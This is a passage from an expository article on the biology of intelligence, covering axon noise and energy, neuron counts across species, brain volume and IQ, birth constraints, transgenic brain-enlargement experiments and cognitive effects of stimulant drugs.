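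| When an axon's width doubles | Bare axon | Insulated axon |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a spike | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| Energy per spike per millimetre | 2 times | About the same |
| Volume | 4 times | 4 times |

These rules cover the energy used by spikes but leave out the energy needed to build and maintain the sheath. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reproduces two estimates that Attwell and Laughlin used as a check: 330 million ATP molecules per spike in a cortical cell with an insulated axon, and 540 million in a hippocampal cell with an uninsulated one. The cells also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

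Energy use is therefore a good reason not to thicken the brain's bare local axons, but not a good reason to avoid thickening the insulated ones in white matter, where the drawback is the extra space they would take up. Wang and colleagues found that larger brains nonetheless have a greater share of thick, insulated axons in their white matter.

### Why axons cannot get much thinner

Ion channels, the proteins that let charged atoms through the membrane, are so small that heat can make them open or close. A voltage change alters the probability that a channel is open but never fully determines whether it is. A neuron gets a reliable signal only by averaging over many channels.

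White, Rubinstein and Kay, in *Channel noise in neurons*, give the rule. If a membrane has N channels and each is open with probability p, the typical fluctuation in the current, as a fraction of its average, is

√((1 − p) / (N × p)).

If each channel is open 1% of the time, about 100 of 10,000 channels are open on average, and the current fluctuates by 10%. With only 100 channels, one is open on average, and the fluctuation is as large as the average current.

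Electrical noise affects thin axons more for two reasons. They have less membrane and so fewer channels, and each open channel has more effect because a narrow fibre resists the flow of charge. Halving the width of a long bare axon multiplies this resistance by about 2.8. In a thin enough axon, one sodium channel that happens to stay open can raise the voltage until neighbouring channels open too, causing a spontaneous spike.

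Faisal, White and Laughlin simulated stray spikes in thin axons in 2005. BioNumbers' *Diameters of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear* gives their critical diameters as 150 nanometres for the axon of a mammal's pyramidal cell, the main excitatory type in the cortex, and 200 nanometres for a squid's axon. Below these diameters, stray spikes become exponentially more frequent. Laughlin told Scientific American that the brain's smallest axons probably already produce about six a second, and that slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

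He also called axons of 150 to 200 nanometres "impossibly noisy", which is stronger than his own simulations support. Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, found about one stray spike a second at 200 nanometres, the average width of the cerebellum's parallel fibres. Communication broke down only below 80 to 100 nanometres. Noise therefore starts to become a problem at 150 to 200 nanometres, and the smallest known axons are thinner than that.

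Noise makes spike timing less precise even before the breakdown. Faisal and Laughlin sent the same input down a simulated 200-nanometre axon 60 times and compared when the spikes arrived. Fewer than 1% of the spikes were lost, but their timing varied by 0.38 milliseconds at the start and by about 0.6 milliseconds after two millimetres. Over that distance, the information in each spike fell from 3.5 bits to 2.6. Axons wider than 500 nanometres were reliable.

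This evidence comes from models, because such a thin axon is very hard to record from, but the models are fairly robust. Faisal and Laughlin varied the density of the channels, the current through each one and several other properties by 50% in either direction, and found no setting that made a thin axon quiet and still let it work. The smallest axons anatomists have found in many species are also close to the predicted limit.

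The average local axon in the cortex is about 300 nanometres wide, so it has some room to shrink. Halving the width of bare axons would slow spikes by about 30%, but if everything else shrank in proportion, spikes would have half as far to go and delays would fall by about 30%. Cell bodies could shrink that much, since they are about 15 micrometres wide and noise becomes disruptive only below 3 micrometres. It is less clear that synapses could. A 30% cut in local delays would be a real improvement, but a small one compared with the differences between species.

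### Quieter neurons in larger brains

Each spike uses more energy in the human cortex than in a rat's, yet a gram of human cortex burns only a third as much glucose. Lennie infers that far fewer of our neurons are active at once. Simões, Andrade and colleagues cite figures showing that excitatory neurons at rest fire on average about 4.3 times a second in rats and 1.15 in humans (*Allometric scaling of brain activity explained by avalanche criticality*, 2025). The human figure is seven times Lennie's, which indicates how uncertain these averages are.

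The usual explanation is that each neuron gets a fixed energy supply, regardless of brain size. This fits the figures well, since a human spike uses 3.3 times as much energy as a rat's, and rat neurons fire 3.7 times as often. Simões and colleagues propose another cause. They simulated networks in which activity spreads in avalanches, with one spike setting off others, and tuned them to the point where avalanches neither die out immediately nor keep growing. As the networks got larger, total activity grew more slowly than the number of neurons, even though the model had no energy limit.

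However, the model predicts a much steeper decline in the average rate per neuron than biologists observe. In the network with 20% inhibitory neurons, a tenfold increase in neurons cuts this rate by 77%, while the figures the paper derives for real animals imply a cut of about 27% in primates and 42% in rodents. Avalanches may still contribute to the decline. The biologists' observations are based on glucose use, so they cannot easily rule out energy as the cause.

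Human neurons also seem to have become more energy-efficient. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* (Szegedi, Douida et al., 2026) reviews a type of inhibitory cell that fires rapidly and uses a great deal of energy. The human cell leaks less charge at rest than a rodent's and needs a smaller voltage change to fire. In humans, 60% to 80% of these cells have some myelin on their axons, compared with 25% to 40% in mice. The human cells' dendrites also branch less, so there is less membrane to maintain.

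Each way of saving energy has a drawback. A membrane that leaks less also responds more slowly, and human cells compensate with extra channels near the cell body. Fewer branches leave less room for synapses. Szegedi and colleagues infer the energy savings from the cells' structure and electrical behaviour, not from measured ATP use. They also compare human cells with rodent cells, so some of these features may be common to all large primates. Even so, the basic design has evidently allowed considerable adjustment as brains grew.

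### A wall or a slope?

Laughlin expects diminishing returns rather than a hard limit, and the noise formula is an example. Halving the fluctuation takes four times as many channels, and halving it again takes 16 times the original number. A channel with a stiffer gate flips by accident less often, but the neuron must use more energy to open it.

The steepness of the slope depends on how hard energy is to obtain, and plentiful food has made it much easier to obtain than it was for our ancestors. On Lennie's figures, ten times as many spikes would slightly more than double the energy use of the cortex, which accounts for 44% of the brain's total. A 20-watt brain would need about 210 more kilocalories a day, roughly the energy in 40 grams of chocolate.

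The body would still have to supply the cortex with about twice as much glucose and oxygen as it does now. That is more than the 50% rise seen in the visual cortex, but it is conceivable, since an infant's brain already uses about half of the body's energy.

It is less clear whether the extra spikes would be useful. Attwell and Laughlin found that a brain uses energy most efficiently with at most 15% of its neurons active at once, and Lennie puts the best share at only a few per cent. Those shares are best when energy is scarce, and more plentiful energy would favour having more neurons active. But nobody has shown that a human brain with more spikes would reason better, and its circuits evolved to work with few. The energy figures show that food supply no longer rules out a brain that uses more energy, but they give no reason to expect that it would be more intelligent.

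### Is the brain already as efficient as it can be?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about the physics of brains and computers, argued in 2022 that the brain is close to the physical limit of efficiency for its task. He starts from Landauer's principle, that erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at body temperature. A switch that used so little energy would be too unreliable to be useful, because using less energy makes errors more likely. Cannell therefore allows about 10⁻¹⁹ joules for a reliable switch.

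He then treats a wire as a row of such switches, each a nanometre long. The brain has about a billion metres of axons and dendrites. If they carry ten bits a second on average, they need at least

10¹⁸ nanometres × 10 bits per second × 10⁻¹⁹ joules = 1 watt.

Cannell assumes that the strongest synapses have eight bits of precision, enough to distinguish about 256 levels. Averaging out the noise at that precision takes about 100,000 charged particles and 10⁻¹⁵ joules. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ such operations a second, the synapses need between 0.1 and 1 watt. Cannell takes the brain's actual consumption to be about 10 watts, so it would be within a factor of ten or so of the limit. He concludes that the brain's slowness is not a defect, because the same circuits running a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts.

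The figures in Karbowski's *Information Thermodynamics* (2024) seem to contradict this because they are compared with a different minimum. Karbowski reports that sending one bit through a synapse takes about 100,000 times *kT*, the physicists' unit of thermal energy, and compares this with Landauer's minimum of 0.7 *kT*, the least energy that any device could use to erase a bit. Cannell's ideal synapse uses roughly as much energy, about 230,000 *kT* per operation, but Cannell's comparison is with the least that a noisy analogue device could use to multiply at high precision.

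Cannell's result therefore depends heavily on the precision he assumes. Each extra bit quadruples the number of particles needed, so a synapse with five bits, near the average he cites from measurements in the hippocampus, needs only 1/64 as much energy as one with eight. He replies that the most precise synapses account for most of the total. That may be true, but the result then depends on how many of them there are and whether thought needs them.

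The rule for wires has a worse problem, because it implies that sending ten billion bits a second down 100 metres of copper cable takes at least 100 watts. One critic pointed out that ordinary network equipment does this in both directions at once with two to five watts at each end. Cannell answered that his rule gives about the right capacitance for the tiny wires in chips. That supports the rule as a description of such wires, but not as a law of physics. Another critic objected that a switch can hold a lot of energy to keep a bit safe without losing all of it as heat.

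Even if Cannell is right about the physics, his conclusion has little bearing on how intelligent a brain can be. A mouse's neurons have much the same parts as ours, so the same argument would make a mouse's brain nearly optimal too, yet more intelligent brains evolved. The brain of John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for quick thinking, presumably used about as much power as anyone else's. Cannell doubts that such people are orders of magnitude more capable, and he limits his claim to tasks like vision that mattered in evolution. He explicitly excludes arithmetic and learned methods of reasoning. Those methods account for much of the difference between a physicist and an equally healthy person with no schooling, and they add almost nothing to the brain's energy use.

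## Comparisons between species and between people

Mice, chimpanzees and humans have brains made of similar kinds of cells, but they differ greatly in ability. Biologists have looked for a single quantity that explains the difference, first brain size and later the number of neurons. Psychologists have asked whether brain size also explains differences in ability between people.

### Brain size relative to body size

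An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's, so weight alone does not put humans first. Larger animals tend to have larger brains, partly because they have more skin and muscle to manage. Across mammals, brain mass grows roughly as the 3/4 power of body mass. A muskrat's body is 16 times as heavy as a mouse's, and its brain is about eight times as heavy. The encephalization quotient, or EQ, compares a species' brain with the brain this rule predicts:

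EQ = brain mass / (k × body mass^(3/4)),

where k is set so that a typical mammal scores 1. Scientific American gives humans an EQ of 7.5, bottlenose dolphins 5.3, the highest-scoring monkeys 4.8 and oxen 0.5.

That order looks sensible, but other EQ comparisons do not. Capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than gorillas, although gorillas have greater cognitive ability, as *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out. African elephants score 1.3 by one estimate, about the same as a squirrel, while *Aging*, a review of elephant biology, puts living elephants at about 2.0. EQ depends on body weight as well as brain size, so if humans became twice as heavy and kept the same brains, their EQ would fall from 7.5 to about 4.5, below a dolphin's.

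### Why primates can have so many neurons

Counting neurons avoids the problem of body size. The figure of 86 billion neurons came from Herculano-Houzel's isotropic fractionator, a method of counting nuclei in a soup of dissolved tissue. Stirring evens out the differences between dense and sparse regions, so it does not matter which drop is counted, but the method destroys the tissue.

In 2007 Herculano-Houzel, Jon Kaas and colleagues compared primates with rodents. An owl monkey's brain has twice the mass of a marmoset's and roughly twice as many neurons. When a rodent's brain doubles in mass, it gains only about 60% more neurons, because the neurons get bigger and sit further apart. If the human brain followed the rodent rule, its 86 billion neurons would make it weigh about 36 kilograms instead of 1.4.

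According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain follows the same scaling rules as other primate brains and stands out only for its total number of neurons. The fit is loose, though. The rules predict 24.5 billion cortical neurons for a brain of our mass, but the usual count is about 16 billion.

Primates avoided the rodents' weight problem by keeping most of their neurons small. Comparisons between species cover only designs that have already evolved, so they cannot rule out another improvement of the same kind.

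### Elephants

Herculano-Houzel first proposed that a species' cognitive ability depends on the combined number of neurons in its cortex and cerebellum. The elephant was an obvious test. In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of one adult male, three times the human figure, but 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum. The cortex had only 5.6 billion neurons, despite having twice the mass of a human cortex.

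Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, while this elephant had 45. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the extra neurons process signals from the trunk or from the very low-pitched calls that elephants exchange. They conclude that the number of neurons in the cortex is what matters. That may well be right, but they dropped the cerebellum from their hypothesis after the elephant contradicted the original version, so the elephant is not strong evidence for the new one.

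### The disputed whales

Whales are a harder case, because two teams have reported more cortical neurons in whales than in humans. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) estimated an average of 37.2 billion in ten long-finned pilot whales. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* (Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues, 2019) reported about 43 billion in the killer whale. Both teams used stereology, in which a researcher counts the cells in small samples of sliced tissue, calculates their density and multiplies it by the volume of the whole cortex.

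Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, applied the soup method to the brain of one male from an Icelandic hunt. They cut the cortex of the right hemisphere into 148 blocks, counted the neurons in each block and doubled the total. They found 3.2 billion cortical neurons, whereas an earlier stereological study of the same species had found 12.8 billion.

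| Species | Brain mass | Cortical neurons, soup method | Cortical neurons, stereology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 1.7 billion | – |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7 billion | – |
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion | about 21 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion | 12.8 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3,608 g | about 3 billion (predicted) | 37.2 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 5.6 billion | – |
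| Killer whale | about 6,100 g | 4.7 billion (predicted) | about 43 billion |

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the high counts to undersampling. Mortensen and colleagues counted only about 198 neurons in each pilot whale, so each counted neuron represented nearly 190 million. But chance cannot explain the gap between 3 billion neurons and 37 billion, because a count of 198 has a random error of about 7%, and the estimates for all ten animals fell between 29 and 46 billion. An error that large would have to be systematic, such as sampling mainly from dense patches or mistaking other cells for neurons.

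The killer whale study contains one such error. Ridgway and colleagues averaged the densities of six cortical layers as if all were equally thick, although the outermost layer is thick and has almost no neurons. If that layer filled a third of the cortex, the corrected average would be 20–40% lower, depending on the thickness of the densest layer. That correction is too small to explain the gap between the study's count and the predicted count, which is nine times lower.

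The soup method could also undercount the whale's neurons, because any that the antibody failed to mark would be counted as other cells. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues argue that it missed none, because their count of other cells roughly matches the stereological one. But 9.6 billion unmarked neurons would explain the whole disagreement and make up only about 7% of their count of other cells, too few for a rough match to rule out. Better evidence comes from the same animal's cerebellum, where the antibody marked 54 billion neurons, which is within the range expected for its size.

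The low figure for the minke whale also fits the pattern across related mammals, such as pigs and giraffes, and is more likely to be right than the high one. The numbers for pilot whales and killer whales are less certain, because the low figures for them are predictions rather than counts. If these two species have about 40 billion cortical neurons, either they are far cleverer than anyone has shown or the number of cortical neurons is a poor guide to intelligence.

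### What else changes with the number of neurons

Even an undisputed count would not show that more neurons cause greater intelligence, because other traits change with neuron number. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* found that in primates, white matter in the frontal lobe grows as the 1.33 power of the rest of the brain, while white matter elsewhere grows as only the 1.12 power. Larger primate brains therefore have both more neurons and proportionally more frontal white matter, and a comparison of a few dozen related species can hardly separate the effects of the two.

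Neurons also differ between species. A minke whale's neurons have shorter dendrites than a giraffe's and fewer of the small spines where synapses form. The whale's neurons all contain a protein that helps produce heat, while only about 35% of cortical neurons do in its land relatives. Some of a whale's brain may serve to keep the rest warm in cold water.

*Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* objects to treating the neocortex as a general-purpose computer that differs between species mainly in capacity. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* finds the evidence ambiguous even for primates, the most studied group.

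Comparing animals of one species removes many of these differences. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* (Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues, 2019) compared guppies from lines bred for large or small brains. The relative brain mass of the lines differed by more than 15%, and the large-brained fish had correspondingly more neurons. Earlier tests had found that they also did better on cognitive tasks. Laboratory mice have shown no such link between neurons and performance. *When larger brains do not have more neurons*, by Herculano-Houzel and three colleagues, reports cell counts from 19 male mice. Mice with more brain cells had smaller cells, so the number of neurons could not be inferred from brain size. Counts from five elderly women suggest that the same may be true of people.

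### A slower cortex

Larger brains take longer to process a sound. In *Cerebral cortical processing time is elongated in human brain evolution* (2022), Itoh, Konoike and colleagues played sounds to awake primates and recorded the response with scalp electrodes. They timed a wave called N1, which marks when the auditory cortex has registered the start of a sound.

| Species | Animals tested | Brain mass | N1 delay |
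|---|---|---|---|
| Common marmoset | 4 | 8 g | 43 ms |
| Rhesus monkey | 7 (N1 clear in 5) | 89 g | 51 ms |
| Chimpanzee | 1 | 376 g | 59 ms |
| Human | 18 | 1,250 g | 104 ms |

The first neurons in the cortex respond after 10 to 20 milliseconds in marmosets, macaques and humans alike, so nearly all the extra delay arises within the cortex. The extra delay is also too long for distance to explain, because a human brain is about 1.5 times as wide as a chimpanzee's but the N1 delay is nearly 1.8 times as long.

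Itoh and colleagues found that the delay rises almost exactly linearly with the number of cortical neurons, by about 4 milliseconds per billion. They suggest that each neuron's waiting time adds up as more neurons take part. But many explanations would fit data from four species, and the line depends on an estimate of 4.9 billion neurons for the chimpanzee. If the chimpanzee has 6 to 7 billion, as in the table of counts, its response comes noticeably earlier than the line predicts.

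If the line continued, doubling the number of human cortical neurons would delay N1 to about 165 milliseconds. That would make it harder to catch a ball, but not necessarily to think. Humans have the slowest response of the four species and are the most intelligent. A longer delay may help because it lets the cortex combine sounds over a longer time, which understanding speech requires.

Among people, though, faster or more direct communication within the brain seems to go with better performance. Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues found in 2009 that people whose brain areas communicate through fewer intermediate areas tend to have higher IQs. Edward Bullmore and colleagues found a similar pattern for working memory in 29 people. In a group of that size, only correlations above about 0.37 are statistically significant, so the correlations such small studies detect tend to be overestimates.

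### Brain volume and test scores

Studies of brain volume are much larger. They compare volume, measured by magnetic resonance imaging, with intelligence test scores. In 2005 Michael McDaniel pooled 37 samples with about 1,500 people and found a correlation of 0.33. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues pooled more than 8,000 people in 2015, including unpublished results, and found 0.24. The unpublished correlations were generally lower, which suggests that researchers had been more likely to publish strong results. The same group's 2022 update, with more than 26,000 people, also gave a correlation in the mid-0.20s.

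UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers, avoids the problem of selective publication because everyone takes the same tests. In 2019, Gideon Nave and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and intelligence in 13,608 participants, after adjusting for height, age, sex and social background. They measured intelligence with a two-minute reasoning test. Such a short test gives noisy scores, which lowers the correlation. Simon Cox and colleagues combined four tests from the same study into a measure of *g* and found a correlation of 0.28.

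On the IQ scale, a correlation of 0.24 means that people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score higher by

0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points

on average. The link is real but says little about any individual. Brain volume accounts for 0.24², or about 6%, of the variation in scores. Among people with exactly the same brain volume, the standard deviation of IQ would still be 14.6 points.

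Part of the link could come from something that affects both, such as childhood nutrition or family income. In 2019, James Lee and colleagues compared siblings, who share much of that background, and found that the one with the larger brain still tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.18 after correcting for measurement error. This is good evidence that brain size, or something closely tied to it, has a small effect of its own.

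### Why the figure does not apply to a doubled brain

Brain volume has a standard deviation of about 10% of the average, or roughly 135 cubic centimetres. If each standard deviation adds that fixed amount, a brain twice the average size is ten standard deviations above average, and the predicted gain is 36 IQ points. If each standard deviation instead multiplies volume by 1.1, doubling takes only about seven of them, and the predicted gain is 26 points. The two methods agree closely across the range of normal brains, so the data cannot show which one to use beyond it.

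The rule fails even for existing differences in brain size. A chimpanzee's brain is nearly seven standard deviations smaller than the average human's, so the same multiplication would give a chimpanzee an IQ of about 75. Men's brains are larger than women's by more than one standard deviation, which should put men about five points ahead, yet the average difference in general intelligence is close to zero. A correlation among people who share a body plan, a developmental programme and a human upbringing cannot predict what happens when those change.

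It is also unclear whether the estimate is too high or too low. A brain of 2,700 cubic centimetres would have longer delays and proportionally more white matter, although it would still be below Hofman's ceiling of about 3,500. If the extra volume came with no extra neurons, there might be no gain. But the threefold difference in size between chimpanzee and human brains accompanied language and science, so the gain from a well-organised larger brain could be far more than 36 points.

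Neanderthals are the closest natural test of whether a larger brain makes humans more intelligent. Their brains averaged between 1,400 and 1,500 cubic centimetres, and the largest known Neanderthal skull held about 1,740. Their brains were at least as large as those of living people, although their bodies were also heavier. Their skulls were long and low where ours are rounded, which suggests that some brain regions had different proportions. They made fine stone tools and used fire, but left much less evidence of art and long-distance trade than the modern humans who replaced them. Researchers dispute how much of that difference was due to their brains and how much to their small, scattered populations. They can measure a brain's volume and shape from a skull, but not how many neurons it had or how they were connected.

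### The birth canal

Many anthropologists have thought that human brains stopped evolving to be larger because birth is so difficult. In 1960, Sherwood Washburn described what he called the obstetrical dilemma. Walking upright favours a narrow pelvis, but a large-brained baby needs a wide one. In his account, evolution compromised by having babies born early, with most of their brain growth still to come. A human newborn's brain has less than 30% of its adult volume, compared with about 40% in chimpanzees.

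Holly Dunsworth and colleagues proposed a rival explanation in 2012, that birth comes when the mother can no longer supply enough energy. Late in pregnancy she uses energy at about twice the resting rate, and people cannot sustain more than about 2 to 2.5 times the resting rate for months. The fetus's needs keep rising, so a much longer pregnancy would push her past that limit. They also noted that human pregnancy is somewhat longer than expected for a primate of our size, which is odd if the pelvis forces babies out early. By their estimate, a birth canal about three centimetres wider would be enough for a baby as developed as a newborn chimpanzee. In 2015, Anna Warrener and colleagues found that people with wider hips used no more energy when walking and running.

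If a wider pelvis had no drawbacks, however, natural selection should have widened it long ago, since obstructed labour killed many mothers and babies before modern medicine. Philipp Mitteroecker and other defenders of the dilemma think the drawback lies instead in the pelvic floor, whose muscles would have to hold up the organs and the fetus across a larger gap. Both limits could be real, with the pelvis restricting the size of the head and the mother's metabolism restricting how long the fetus can grow.

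Caesarean birth removes the limit set by the birth canal, but the mother must still feed the baby's larger brain until delivery. A newborn with twice the usual brain volume would have a head about 26% wider, or roughly 12 centimetres across instead of 9.5, which a surgeon could deliver. Mitteroecker and colleagues calculated in 2016 that Caesareans might already have raised the share of babies too large for the birth canal from 3% to between 3.3% and 3.6%. This estimate comes from a model rather than a measured genetic change, and better nutrition also produces larger babies. Surgery removes a disadvantage of larger brains without adding an advantage, so it would not make brains grow over generations unless people with larger brains also had more children.

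Neither limit applies to growth after birth, when the human brain adds more than two-thirds of its adult volume. A child whose brain grew faster or for longer could be born with a head of ordinary size, which would fit through the pelvis, and still end up with a much larger brain. Such a child would need more food and perhaps more years of care, which may have been more than a family of foragers could provide.

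## Experiments that try to improve a living brain

Biologists can put human DNA into other animals to test more directly whether a particular difference in DNA made a brain larger or better, which comparisons between species cannot show. Nobody does the equivalent in people, so experiments on people use drugs, weak electric currents and implants on brains that have already developed.

### Growing a larger cortex

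The neurons of the neocortex come from progenitor cells, which divide in the fetal brain before producing neurons. If these progenitors doubled in number once more, the cortex would have twice as many neurons, so a small change in cell division can have a large effect. *ARHGAP11B*, a gene found only in humans, may have caused such a change in our ancestors. It arose about five million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene, and a change to a single DNA letter gave its protein the ending that makes it work.

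Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*, found that ferrets given the gene ARHGAP11B had more progenitors, which produced neurons for longer. But that experiment, like earlier ones in mice, made the gene unusually active. Heide, Haffner and colleagues (2020), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B increases size and folding of primate neocortex*, put the gene into marmosets with its human control sequence, so that it was about as active as in a human fetus. By day 101 of pregnancy, the marmosets' neocortex was larger than normal and folded, whereas an ordinary marmoset's is smooth at that age.

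The team never let these marmosets be born. *Genetically modified non-human primate fetuses as models* (Heide and Huttner, 2020) explains that nobody could predict how the animals would behave, and that extra cortex can be a disease. People with abnormally large or over-folded brains can have seizures. The marmosets are therefore good evidence that the gene enlarges a primate's cortex, but they provide no evidence about its effect on mental ability.

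In *Expression of human-specific ARHGAP11B in mice leads to neocortex expansion*, Xing, Kubik-Zahorodna and colleagues (2021) raised mice with the human gene ARHGAP11B to adulthood. The mice's neocortex stayed larger than normal, with more neurons in its upper layers. The researchers then gave the mice four tests of learning and memory. *Human-specific gene makes mice smarter*, a statement from MPI-CBG, the German institute that led the work, describes one of the tests. The mice lived in a cage with water bottles at its corners until the researchers limited water to a single corner, which changed every day. Mice with the human gene made fewer mistakes in finding the right corner.

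They were also less anxious and stayed longer in the brightly lit centre of a test arena. A calmer mouse may explore more and so find the water sooner without having a better memory. *Human SERPINA3 induces neocortical folding and improves cognitive ability in mice* reports a similar combination for another human gene. The mice had a larger, folded cortex into adulthood and did better on cognitive tests. Few experiments have found both a larger cortex and better cognition in the same animals, and even in these it is hard to separate the effect of the extra cortex from the gene's other effects.

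### A 12% increase that shrank

HARE5 is an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that controls how active a nearby gene is. It is one of about 3,000 human accelerated regions, sequences that stayed almost the same in other animals but changed quickly in humans. Duke Today (2015) reported that mice with the human version had brains 12% larger in area than mice with the chimpanzee version. The researchers had added the sequence to the mouse genome together with an extra copy of the gene it controls. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* pointed out that the researchers did not control for where the new DNA landed, which can affect how active it is.

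Ten years later, the same laboratory ran a cleaner experiment, described in *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis* (Liu, Silver and colleagues, 2025). They replaced the mouse's own HARE5 with the human version, at the same place in the genome. The effect was smaller. One of the journal's referees put the increase in cortical size at about 6%, while another put it at 2–3% and called it "extremely mild". The first referee also noted a 12.5–21.9% rise in neurons. When the team recounted, the rise was still significant in three-week-old mice but no longer in newborns, possibly because the marker they used misses many young neurons.

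The regions of the enlarged cortex also worked more independently of one another. A referee asked whether this meant connections had been lost. Liu and colleagues counted synapses and found no overall change, but because more neurons shared the same number of synapses, each neuron may have had fewer.

ZME Science reported in May 2025 that nobody yet knew whether these mice were smarter, but that tests were under way. Debra Silver, who leads the laboratory, calls the changes "subtle" in Duke University's *What Makes Us Human*, because HARE5 is only one enhancer and the human version differs from the chimpanzee's by four DNA letters. Some people with autism have variants in the same sequence.

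### Better performance without a larger brain

Shi, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Transgenic rhesus monkeys carrying the human MCPH1 gene copies*, found that the human version of the gene *MCPH1* slowed the development of monkeys' brains but did not enlarge them. Enlargement had seemed likely because faults in the gene give people unusually small brains. Grey matter in the cortex reached its greatest volume an average of 164 days later than in ordinary macaques, a delay that resembles the long childhood of humans.

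The monkeys also took a memory test, in which they saw a coloured shape on a touchscreen, waited up to 32 seconds and then had to pick it out. Those with the human gene chose correctly more often and responded faster. The obvious explanation is that developing for longer made their brains more adaptable, but the sample was tiny, with at most five transgenic monkeys. The team had produced 11. Two died when a twin pregnancy miscarried, one died of unknown causes at 76 days, and the researchers killed three as fetuses to study their brains.

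Upbringing may also have affected the result. People raised the transgenic monkeys, while mothers raised three of the six ordinary monkeys used for the brain scans. If the ordinary monkeys in the memory test had a similar mix of upbringings, the transgenic monkeys may have done better partly because they were more at ease with people and screens. The result justifies a larger experiment, but it is weak evidence that the gene improves memory.

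The best-known "smart" mice came earlier and also had brains of normal size. In 1999 Joe Tsien and colleagues changed the NMDA receptor, a channel at synapses that opens fully only when the sending and receiving neurons are active together. When the channel opens, it starts the process that strengthens the synapse. A part of the receptor called NR2B keeps the channel open longer, and young animals have more of it than adults. Mice with extra NR2B remembered objects for longer, found a hidden platform in a pool of water sooner and learned more quickly that a signal no longer meant a shock.

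In 2001 Min Zhuo's laboratory found that these mice also reacted more strongly to lasting pain, because pain pathways use the same receptors. Evolution gives reason to expect such drawbacks, since a change with only benefits should already have spread. Outperforming ordinary laboratory mice also may not mean outperforming healthy wild ones, because laboratory mice live in bare cages and learn better when given toys and running wheels.

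Selective breeding can change how well an animal learns without enlarging its brain or adding foreign DNA. Goncerzewicz, Bonda-Ostaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus*, studied mice bred for a high or low resting metabolism, which by then differed by 50% between the two groups. The high-metabolism mice learned better in two tasks, although they had no larger a brain or hippocampus, a structure essential for forming memories. Their hippocampus did have a higher density of an enzyme that indicates energy use.

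The evidence for changes in their neurons is only borderline. Neurons were packed more densely than in mice bred at random, but not significantly more than in the low-metabolism mice. Goncerzewicz and colleagues treated each breeding line, rather than each mouse, as a separate piece of evidence, because mice from the same line share chance genetic differences. Counting the mice individually would have lowered the p-value from 0.05 to below 0.001. If the pattern holds, better learning came from how the existing tissue worked, and it used more energy.

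### Drugs in healthy adults

Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, is a medicine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil is a medicine for narcolepsy. Healthy people also take both drugs to study or work. Methylphenidate raises the levels of two chemical messengers, dopamine and noradrenaline. Modafinil also affects these messengers, but less is known about how.

*Pills or Push-Ups?* cites an early meta-analysis that found a large benefit from methylphenidate, 1.4 standard deviations. According to *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, the same meta-analysis found a benefit for memory but none for attention or for planning and self-control. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled more trials in healthy adults and found much smaller effects.

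| Drug | Average effect across all tests | Largest effect on one ability |
|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 standard deviations | 0.43 (recall) |
| Modafinil | 0.12 standard deviations | 0.28 (updating information in memory) |
| Dextroamphetamine | No significant effect | – |

If the effect size of 0.21 carried over to an IQ test, it would add about three points while the drug was active. The effect size of 0.43 for recall would take an average person to about the 67th percentile. Results vary between trials. Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, tested 48 healthy men and found better recall a day later with methylphenidate, better sustained attention with caffeine, and no significant benefit from modafinil. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* found no improvement at any of several doses, although participants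 felt better. Many of them had scored close to the maximum on the attention tests, which left little room to show a gain.

Most of these tests are short and simple. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a task closer to a hard problem at work. Forty adults aged 18 to 35 each took single doses of methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, one per session, in four sessions at least a week apart. In each session, they had to choose items of different weights and values to fit into a knapsack with a weight limit, making the total value as high as possible. Picking the items with the most value for their weight solves the easy cases, but the harder ones need a systematic search.

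People found the best solution to the knapsack problems about half the time, with or without a drug. On methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem and made six more moves. Dextroamphetamine had similar effects, but the increases with modafinil were too small to be significant. On all three drugs, each move added less value than on a placebo, and the total value reached was slightly lower. People tried harder but less systematically, and their first full knapsack had less in common with the best one.

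People whose moves were better than average after a placebo tended to make worse than average moves on the drugs, and vice versa. For methylphenidate, the correlation between move quality on the placebo and on the drug was −0.43. Luck on the placebo day could weaken the correlation but would not by itself make it negative. The result still needs replication. People who responded well to methylphenidate tended to respond badly to dextroamphetamine, which is strange because the two drugs act in such similar ways.

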